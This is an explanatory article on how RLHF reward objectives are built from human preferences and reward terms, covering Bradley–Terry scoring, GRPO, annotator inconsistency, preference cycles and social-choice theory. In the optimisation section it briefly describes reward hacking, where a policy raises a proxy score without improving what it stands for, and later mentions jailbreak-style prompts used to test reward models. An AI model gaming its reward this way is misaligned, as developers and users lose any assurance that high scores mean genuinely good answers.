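# Specifying AI objectives by satisfied preferences and reward terms: how the scores are measured, combined and optimised, and where they fail

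## Background: how preferences and reward terms become a training objective

A training objective is the quantity that developers adjust an AI system to increase. For some machines it is easy to write down. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and nothing otherwise. For a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, nobody can write a comparable formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. Developers therefore build the objective from judgements they can collect or compute, such as which of two answers a person prefers, whether a result matches the known solution, or whether the text follows a required format. They turn these judgements into numbers, combine them into one score per answer, and train the model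 to produce answers that score higher.

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. For a language model, the action is a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x*, so the model itself is the policy, written π(*y*|*x*). The reward is a number that scores the answer. Where no formula for the reward exists, developers train a second model, the reward model, on examples of human judgement to predict it. Its output is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what people care about.

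### One cycle of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy against a reward model fitted to human judgements. Lambert treats OpenAI's 2022 recipe for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, as the standard one.

Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Developers first train this model on roughly 10,000 instructions paired with good responses, so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. The model then writes several answers to the same prompt, and people mark which they prefer. OpenAI did this for about 33,000 prompts. From these comparisons the developers fit the reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number as the score. They adjust it until the answers people preferred tend to get higher scores. The usual fitting formula, the Bradley–Terry model, uses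 only the difference between two scores, so a score has no meaning by itself, and adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction.

In the last stage, the policy answers a further set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaces the raters at this stage and scores text they never saw.

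That is risky, because the reward model learned from answers written by a particular model and becomes less trustworthy as the policy moves away from them. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The first part is the average reward of the policy's answers. In the second, π_ref is the reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage, and *D*_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

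$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The distance between the policy and the reference model is zero when the two match and grows as the policy favours answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The constant β sets the penalty for each unit of distance.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. A policy that always gave the better answer would raise the average reward from 0.5 to 1, at a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 1, the total (average reward minus β times the divergence) is 0.31, which is worse than the 0.5 from keeping the reference model unchanged. The best policy for this β gives the better answer about 73% of the time, for a total of 0.62. If β is 0.1, the best policy gives it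 more than 99.99% of the time. The penalty depends only on how far the policy moves from the reference model, so a real improvement and an exploitation of the reward model's errors are penalised equally if they move it equally far.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert describes later recipes that add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics or coding problem, so no reward model is needed. By 2026 several laboratories were training separate specialist models this way and then merging their skills into a single model.

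### GRPO: scoring an answer against its siblings

A raw reward does not settle whether training should make an answer more or less likely. A score of 0.7 may be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one. The algorithm needs the advantage, meaning how much better an answer did than could be expected on that prompt. PPO, the algorithm most early RLHF relied on, trains a separate network to estimate what to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper, drops that network. It samples a group of *G* answers to the same prompt and compares each with the rest:

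$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here *r_i* is the reward of answer *i* and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much changing any probability in a single update can increase the objective.

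Suppose the group has sixteen answers, the number that Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, sampled per question, and that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If eight are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is correct, its advantage is about +3.9, and each of the fifteen failures gets about −0.26. If all sixteen earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the prompt teaches nothing. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) does, to avoid dividing by zero.)

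Lambert explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra influence to prompts on which nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail, so a variant called Dr. GRPO omits this step. In the example above, the lone correct answer would then get +0.94, and a correct answer in the evenly split group would get +0.5. The drawback, Lambert notes, is that a rare success on a hard problem counts for less, when it may be just what the model should learn from.

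The KL penalty has also become weaker in practice. Guo and colleagues set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy could drift further from the original model. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which studies models that use tools for mathematics, omits the penalty.

The reward *r_i* is a single number. When an answer is scored on several criteria, GRPO uses only the total, so two answers in a group with equal totals get the same advantage even if their scores on each criterion differ.

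### Two kinds of count

The reward can count two different things, the first of which is satisfied preferences. People express preferences by choosing between two answers shown side by side, giving a thumbs up or down, or rating an answer from 1 to 5. Developers also infer preferences from what users click, how long they keep a page open, and whether they have to ask the same question again.

The other is the reward terms an answer earns. A reward term is one numerical component of the score, awarded when an answer meets a standard the developers chose beforehand, such as correctness, format or safety. A rubric, which lists weighted criteria for a particular prompt, extends this idea to tasks without a single right answer. Where a program can check the answer, even a few terms can improve a model substantially. Guo and colleagues trained their first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on just two equally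 weighted terms, an accuracy reward and a format reward for putting the reasoning between designated tags. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

An answer can do well on one count and badly on the other. Suppose the prompt is "What does a $40 coat cost after a 25% discount?" Answer A puts its reasoning inside the required tags, but a fifth of the words in that reasoning are Chinese, and the answer ends with just "$30". Answer B's reasoning is all in English but lacks the tags, and it ends with a friendly explanation that the coat now costs $30 and the buyer saves $10. Ten people compare the two answers. A program also scores both, giving up to one point each for accuracy, format and the share of words in the right language. This example uses DeepSeek's reward terms with invented figures.

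| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| People who prefer it, out of ten | 3 | 7 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| Format | 1 | 0 |
| Language consistency | 0.8 | 1 |
| Sum of reward terms | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Training on the preferences would push the model towards B, and training on the terms would push it towards A. Both counts are correct, but they differ because the ten people had no use for the tags, which matter to developers who want to separate reasoning from answer, and the list of terms has no entry for a helpful explanation. A preference can reflect anything the person noticed, but it doesn't record what that was. It also depends on the alternative, so A might have won all ten votes against a worse response. A reward term is explicit and can score a response on its own, but it gives no credit for anything missing from the list.

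In practice developers mix the two. For the final stage of DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues wrote the reward as a sum:

$$\text{Reward}=\text{Reward}_{\text{reasoning}}+\text{Reward}_{\text{general}}+\text{Reward}_{\text{language}}$$

The general part includes the output of a reward model, either one for helpfulness or one for safety, depending on the prompt. The helpfulness model learned from preferences between 66,000 pairs of answers, so its score adds satisfied preferences as another reward term. These preferences came from DeepSeek's earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than from people. DeepSeek used it to judge each pair four times with the order shuffled, and kept the pairs with a clear average verdict. The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with responses individually labelled safe or unsafe, rather than compared with each other.

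### Where the idea of a single number comes from

The practice of representing what someone wants by one number is much older than machine learning. Economists call the number utility, and its best-known justification is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns a person who chooses among gambles, and it asks four things of that person's preferences:

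- Completeness: the person can rank any two options, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of some third thing does not change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences meet these conditions if and only if one can give every outcome a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. The continuity condition shows how to find these numbers. If someone prefers apples to bananas and bananas to chocolate, we can score an apple 1 and chocolate 0. If they would find a 60% chance of an apple and a 40% chance of chocolate just as good as a certain banana, the banana scores 0.6. Any other two numbers would work in place of 0 and 1 as long as the apple's is higher,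 so the theorem gives no common scale for adding different people's numbers.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, applied the idea to machines. His 2004 reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum, over time, of a single numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identified the conditions a goal must meet for this to hold. The four conditions above allow a designer to define the reward for a step as the utility it adds, but that amount may depend on everything that happened before. A fifth condition is needed for the reward to depend only on the latest step. Under this condition, adding the same first step to the start of two histories may change the preference between them only by multiplying its strength by a factor between 0 and 1, which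 is determined by that step. Whether all goals meet such conditions is disputed, and Skalse and Abate argue in *The Reward Hypothesis is False* that some provably do not.

Sutton's sum runs over time, while the sum in DeepSeek's formula runs over criteria. Standard RLHF treats a whole answer as one step, so it has no sum over time. Von Neumann and Morgenstern give a reason to think that one consistent person's preferences fit on a single scale, but no reason to think that the number on that scale is a sum of separate parts for correctness, format and safety. Developers who add reward terms together are making that further assumption.

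### Where a score can part from what people value

Things can go wrong at four steps: choosing what to count, recording a judgement, combining it with others, and optimising the result.

A click records which answer a person chose, but not how strongly they preferred it. Lambert reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT asked him to choose between two answers with almost the same content, and a click there looks the same in the data as one that reflects a strong conviction. The preferred answer can also be wrong, because if both answers are wrong, the better one is still recorded as preferred.

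Combining reward terms requires someone to decide how much each term counts relative to the others. Guo and colleagues found that their language-consistency term slightly lowered the model's performance, but they kept it because people find the resulting text more readable. That may well have been the right choice, but the formula applies the same trade-off to every prompt, including those from users who would have preferred better performance.

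Optimising a policy against a score can exploit errors in the score. Guo and colleagues used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of their final stage, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises the proxy score without improving what the proxy stands for, or while damaging it. For reasoning tasks, they avoided learned reward models.

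Developers choose what to score before any of these steps, and better data or gentler training will not correct a poor choice. DeepSeek's helpfulness model scored only the final summary of each answer, a deliberate choice to avoid interfering with the reasoning of the model being trained. An answer with muddled reasoning therefore loses no points under that term as long as its summary reads well.

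## Turning choices and ratings into scores

Each instrument for collecting people's judgements keeps some of the judgement and loses the rest.

| Instrument | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between two answers | The answer the person chose | Strength, ties |
| Choice with a tie option | The choice, or "about the same" | Strength |
| Graded comparison ("slightly" or "much" better) | The choice and a rough strength | Whether two people mean the same by "much" |
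| Rating of a single answer, such as 1 to 5 | A place on the scale | What the person compared it with |
| Thumbs up or down | Approval or disapproval | Strength, and the views of everyone who clicked nothing |

Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, gives examples of the design choices involved. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between answers from two AI models, offers a tie button. Anthropic's scale for early versions of Claude had eight points and no midpoint, so annotators had to favour one answer. Almost all developers later reduce each comparison to a chosen and a rejected answer before they fit a reward model, so much of this detail is lost, including the difference between "slightly better" and "much better".

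People often declare ties when they can, and a forced choice would record each tie as a preference for one option. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, with one answer in each pair written with access to personal memories and the other without. They rated 148 of 821 pairs as about the same. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators marked 39 of 96 pairs as equally good.

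None of the instruments in the table offers the option "I can't compare these", which is different from a tie. If two answers are exactly tied, a small improvement to one should make people prefer it. But someone who finds one answer kinder and the other more accurate, and has no view on how to weigh kindness against accuracy, may still be undecided after the improvement. The completeness condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem excludes such cases by assuming that people can compare any two options. Some people may also have no opinion at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers.

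A vote also does not record the voter's reason. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included. Two people who asked for truthfulness could vote for the same answer for incompatible reasons. Many people also separated what a model should do by default from what it should do on request. A vote between two answers cannot express that distinction, or show whether the voter was thinking of their own taste or the public good.

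The voter's situation is missing too. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million comparisons, most of them inferred from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. The inference assumes that readers preferred a comment if it appeared later than another and still has a higher score. The resulting data don't distinguish an idle upvote from a considered judgement by someone who needed the answer.

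### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns these records into scores. It gives each answer a positive strength *s* and assumes that an answer wins votes in proportion to its strength:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{s_A}{s_A+s_B}$$

An answer three times as strong as its rival should win three votes in four. To allow scores of any size, including negative ones, we write each strength as *s* = *e^r*, where *r* is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by *e* to the power *r_A* gives

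$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

The function σ, the sigmoid, converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A gap of zero gives one half.

Developers then look for the scores that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. If the votes are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the single votes. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into a loss to minimise, which Lambert writes for one comparison as

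$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here *y_c* is the chosen answer, *y_r* the rejected one, and θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the reward model.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so the votes determine the scores only up to an added constant. Each comparison is between answers to the same prompt, so this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another is therefore no evidence that the first answer is better.

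For a single pair we can find the best gap by hand. Suppose *k* of *n* people choose A, and call the gap Δ. The logarithm of the probability of their votes is

$$k\log\sigma(\Delta)+(n-k)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

Its slope with respect to Δ is *k* − *n*σ(Δ), which is zero when σ(Δ) equals the win rate *k*/*n*. Solving for the gap gives

$$\Delta=\log\frac{k}{n-k}$$

A 60% win rate gives a score gap of log(60/40), or 0.41. A 75% win rate gives 1.10 and a 95% win rate gives 2.94. A unanimous vote has no finite best gap, because the fit keeps improving as the scores move apart. Many preference datasets have only one vote per pair, which is always unanimous, so the reward model has to estimate a sensible gap from votes on similar pairs.

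### Agreement counts as strength

Suppose a hundred people compare two copies of a recipe, one with a misspelt word, and 95 choose the clean copy. Another hundred compare two replies to someone deciding whether to withdraw life support from a parent. Sixty prefer one reply and forty the other, and nearly all of them care a great deal. The gap in scores is 2.94 between the recipes and 0.41 between the replies, so the gap for the trivial difference is about seven times as large as the gap for the serious one.

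These gaps affect how far training shifts the policy from the reference model. If the reference model gives each answer in a pair a probability of one half and the penalty constant β is 1, the best policy gives the clean recipe 95% of the time and the majority's reply 60% of the time, so it shifts much more towards correct spelling than towards the majority's reply.

Treating agreement as a measure of preference strength can reasonably be defended. If people share the same taste and differ only through random error, the error will often hide a small difference between two options but rarely a large one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference which developers can defensibly train on. Some evidence also suggests that one person's choices are more consistent when the preference is stronger. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants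 repeated 75 comparisons in total after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer in 34 of the 46 cases they had first marked "much better" (73.9%) and in 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly better" (58.6%).

The defence fails when the voters really disagree. A 60–40 split can mean that everyone leans slightly towards A, or that two groups hold firm, opposing views, and the formula gives the same score gap in both cases.

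Even without camps, votes between similar models can be more lopsided than their scores predict. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as their Bradley–Terry scores predicted, compared with 1.26 times for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 times for models from the same laboratory. Bakshi and colleagues' explanation is that near-copies differ in only a few details, and people decide on those. The error was modest in practice. On votes held out from the fit, plain scores put the odds between related models about 9% too close to even, and correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

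### How far people agree, with others and with themselves

Agreement between annotators depends heavily on the question. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people shown the same pair of arguments agreed on which was more persuasive only 56.0% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.118. In *TaP* (2025), agreement approached 80% on 300 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. Nine annotators in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) rated 300 responses individually, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.967. This correlation isn't comparable with the other figures, because it can be very high when some responses are plainly much better than others, even if the annotators would disagree about a close pair.

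People don't always agree with themselves either. Participants who returned after three days repeated 68.0% of their choices across both strengths. The sample is small, but it suggests that even people judging answers to their own questions would give a noticeably different dataset on another day.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problem in two public datasets of ratings. One annotator in PRISM, the survey that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also used, had rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues then found pairs of similar prompts that one person had rated, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. There were 136 such cases among 683 pairs in PRISM, and 240 among 673 in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. Some of those prompts differed in meaning, but even when they were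 equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort these cases by cause. A non-attitude is a response from someone with no real opinion, such as the ratings of the greeting. A constructed preference is one the person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, one annotator rated the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Constructed preferences still carry some information, so discarding all unstable ratings would waste data.

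Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the errors in PluriHarms are skewed in one direction, so they would not average out over many votes, as errors are usually assumed to. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. I would give this less weight than the repeated ratings, because anyone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and that alone would produce part of the pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

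Asking annotators to explain their choices may not expose weak preferences. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between AI responses and then justified their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the justification page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised features that only the rejected response had. The page didn't show the two responses side by side, so poor memory for unfamiliar text may explain part of the result.

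Wu also tested how unreliable votes affect a reward model by reversing some of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers for a model with 86 million parameters. Halving it for a model with 2 billion took about 33%. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher, by only 0.9 percentage points.

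The Bradley–Terry formula shows why. If 95% of people prefer A to B and we reverse 16.3% of their votes at random, A's win rate falls to about 80% and the best-fitting gap between the two scores falls from 2.94 to 1.41. A still scores higher, so accuracy doesn't reflect the smaller gap. Developers who check only accuracy could miss a large distortion in the scores that the policy trains on. In Wu's experiment, reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal and did much more damage than reversing the 30% with the largest gaps. Real errors are probably more like the first kind, since people are least consistent about close pairs.

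### Cycles

A single score per answer puts all the answers in one line, so it cannot represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that three people can produce one even if each has a perfectly orderly ranking:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C |
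| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. Scores that matched these results would need *r_A* > *r_B*, *r_B* > *r_C* and *r_C* > *r_A*, which is impossible. The best Bradley–Terry fit makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Each answer won three of its six votes, so all three get the same score, and the model predicts an even split for every pair. A large number of random votes would produce nearly the same scores.

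The scores come out equal only because each pair got the same number of votes. Suppose the developers collected thirty votes on A against B and three on each of the other pairs, with every result still two to one. The best scores are then 0.59 for A, 0.29 for C and 0 for B, so C ranks above B although B beat it. (With equal numbers of votes, the ranking follows total wins, a rule that voting theorists call the Borda count.)

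Cycles also arise by accident when votes are noisy. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alos Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) argues that these accidental cycles pose little problem for models of choice. To separate them from real cycles, *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) fitted Bradley–Terry scores to 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 models, simulated the votes 2,000 times from the fitted model, and measured how cyclic each simulation was. The real votes were more cyclic than noise would readily explain (p = 0.008), but their misfit with the model was small. *Inclusion Arena* (2025), which collects votes inside working apps, found that its data fit a single ranking better than Chatbot Arena's did.

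Both of these concern models compared over many prompts. For individual texts, there is more evidence about AI judges, the language models that developers use in place of human annotators. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four AI judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges assessed coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of the triples formed a cycle. Between 33% and 67% of the documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion. The share of documents is higher because eight summaries make 56 triples, and a single cycle is enough for a document to count. Methods that repair cycles did not consistently bring the rankings closer to human ones, and Gupta and Kumar conclude that the cycles are sparse noise.

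The size of a preference looks less reliable than its direction. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), an AI judge compared 80 responses in every possible pair and produced cycles in only 639 of 82,160 triples. The study also checked a stricter condition: if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A should beat C at least 80% of the time. The judge met this condition in only 80.2% of cases. The Bradley–Terry model is stricter still. It adds the score gaps between A and B and between B and C, so in this example it predicts that A beats C 90% of the time.

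*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that cycles in a language model's choices may come from mixing several coherent rankings, much like the cycle in the three raters' votes. If so, a cycle in pooled data doesn't necessarily mean that any of the underlying rankings is inconsistent.

### What richer models recover

Graded comparisons can restore some of the lost strength. One method subtracts a margin *m* from the gap inside the loss, with a larger margin for a stronger preference:

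$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)-m\big)$$

Suppose sixty people call A slightly better and forty call B much better. The plain model scores A 0.41 above B. If "slightly" has a margin of 0 and "much" a margin of 3, the best fit puts B ahead by 0.48. If the margin for "much" is 1 instead, A leads by 0.03. The method uses strength of preference, but the developers' choice of margin decides which answer wins, and the data don't show that one person's "much" equals another's. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* instead dropped the "slightly better" judgements because they were less repeatable. It kept 291 clear judgements, which made the data cleaner but lost the subtle cases.

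Response times can also indicate how strong a preference is, according to economics research cited in *Time is Knowledge* (2024). An annotation site could easily log them, but it would have to separate hesitation from the time needed to read a long answer.

Ties are easier to use. Suppose ninety of a hundred people call two answers equal, six prefer A and four prefer B. If developers drop the ties, the gap between the two scores is 0.41, the same as for a 60–40 split without ties. Counting each tie as half a win for each answer gives 51 to 49 and a gap of 0.04. Some more elaborate models also predict how often people will declare a tie. When Bakshi and colleagues added four to six parameters to the Bradley–Terry model, most of the improvement in predicting new votes came from modelling ties.

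Cycles require giving up the single score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, which gives each answer a list of numbers (a vector) and computes a score only for a pair. The pair's score changes sign when the two answers swap places. With two numbers per answer, the simplest such rule is

$$s(A,B)=a_1b_2-a_2b_1,\qquad P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\big(s(A,B)\big)$$

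If A, B and C are placed at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), then *s*(A,B), *s*(B,C) and *s*(C,A) all equal 0.87, and each answer beats the next 70% of the time. There is then no longer a best answer to train towards. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* considers a Nash equilibrium instead, meaning a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this example, that policy gives each answer a third of the time. The misfit in the Arena votes was small, so the gain from this more complex method may be small too. The method also doesn't help measure strength of preference, because the pair scores still come from win rates.

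Disagreement between people needs a different fix. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a group of reward models so that the share of models preferring an answer matches the share of annotators who do. For the life-support replies, about 60% of the models should favour one reply and 40% the other, and each model can have a large gap between its two scores. The group can therefore represent two firm camps, which a single model with a gap of 0.41 cannot do. The method requires votes from at least two annotators on each pair, and more for a precise estimate of the split. It also produces several scores for each answer, which someone must still combine into one to train a policy in the usual way.

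## Adding up the preferences of different people

A reward model has to give each answer one score, even when the people who compared the answers disagree. Fitting one model to many people's comparisons therefore combines their preferences by a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this rule is the Borda count, which ranks answers by their total wins.

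### Why the fit ranks answers by Borda count

Suppose the developers have unlimited votes on a prompt, compare every pair of its *m* answers equally often, and can give each answer any score. The Borda score of an answer *y* is its average share of the vote against an answer *z* drawn at random (counting *y* against itself as one half):

$$B(y)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{z}P(y\text{ beats }z)$$

The theorem is that the Bradley–Terry scores put the answers in the same order as their Borda scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. It starts from the match between predicted and actual wins at the best fit, which holds because a tiny change to any one score then leaves the loss unchanged:

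$$\sum_{z}\sigma(r_y-r_z)=\sum_{z}P(y\text{ beats }z)$$

The right side is *m* times the Borda score. The left side is the function *f*(*t*) = Σ σ(*t* − *r_z*), evaluated at *t* = *r_y*. This function is the same for every answer and increases with *t*, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher *r*. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

The Borda winner can lose a direct vote. Suppose 60 people rank three answers A > B > C and 40 rank them B > C > A. Each row of this table gives an answer's share of the vote against the others:

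| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A beats B by 60 to 40, but B gets more votes in total because everyone prefers it to C. The best-fitting scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, so the model predicts that A would win only 42% of votes against B. If the developers remove C, which is nobody's favourite, A scores 0.41 above B, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

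The share of C among the sampled answers can decide whether A or B wins. If that share is *q*, B's lead over A in Borda score is 0.5*q* − 0.1, so B wins when C is more than a fifth of the sample. The language model that writes the answers may paraphrase the same answer many times, and Halpern and colleagues point out that each paraphrase counts as another rival. A would win if the model wrote C one time in ten, but B would win if versions of C filled a third of the sample.

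B may still be the better choice, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 40 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda favours broadly acceptable answers, and note the usual complaint that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. They also note that many developers collect several votes on each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. A model fitted to those majority choices ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which is called the Copeland rule. Under that rule, A would come first.

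### Mild majorities and strong minorities

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. As an invented illustration, suppose reading about the grant loses 80% of users 1 unit of benefit each and gains the other 20% 20 units each. Mentioning the grant raises the average benefit by 3.2 units, but 80% of users prefer the answer that leaves it out, so the reward model scores mentioning it 1.39 lower.

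More data would not help. Suppose half of users gain 3 units from answer B compared with A, and the other half lose 1. B is better by 1 unit on average. Now suppose half gain 1 and the other half lose 3, so B is worse by 1 unit on average. If people always vote for the answer that benefits them more, both populations split evenly, and no algorithm given only the votes can distinguish them.

Disagreement does not always cause this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted order matches the order of average benefit if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer (with a mild condition on its shape). Taste in jokes might come close to meeting these conditions, but the Pell Grant doesn't, because it matters a great deal to some people and hardly at all to the rest.

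Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when annotators apply different criteria. In the HH-RLHF dataset, some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, but the reward model is trained without that information. The researchers gave reward models pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. A model trained on the helpfulness votes scored the harmful response higher 52.4% of the time, one trained on the harmlessness votes 3.7%, and one trained on both 25.1%. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each response, which is wide where the votes conflict, and judged responses by the bottom of the range. One version scored the harmful response higher 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the standard model trained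 on both sets of votes.

### Arrow's theorem and comparing people

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no way of combining rankings avoids every problem of this kind. His theorem concerns rules that take any set of individual rankings of three or more options and return one collective ranking, complete and without cycles. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- Unanimity: if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
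- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
- No dictator: no single person's ranking always decides the result.

Borda fails the independence condition, as the effect of C shows. Majority voting on each pair meets all three conditions but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking.

Arrow's rules use only rankings, not how strongly people feel. Comparing strength of feeling between people requires a common scale, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives each person a separate one. Suppose Ann's utilities are 1 for A and 0 for B, and Ben's are 0 for A and 0.8 for B. A has the higher total, 1 to 0.8. Twice those utilities would describe Ben's preferences among gambles equally well, but B would then win by 1.6 to 1. Amartya Sen later showed that Arrow's result still holds if we know everyone's utilities but cannot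 compare them between people.

Developers can put people's preferences on a common scale by assumption, for example by scoring everyone's favourite option 1 and least favourite 0. This treats a person with a mild interest in the topic as having as much at stake as a person whose health depends on the answer.

### Harsanyi's argument for a sum

If we can compare people's utilities, there is a well-known argument for adding them up. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if individuals and society all rank gambles as von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions require, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) relies on this argument to justify weighted sums.

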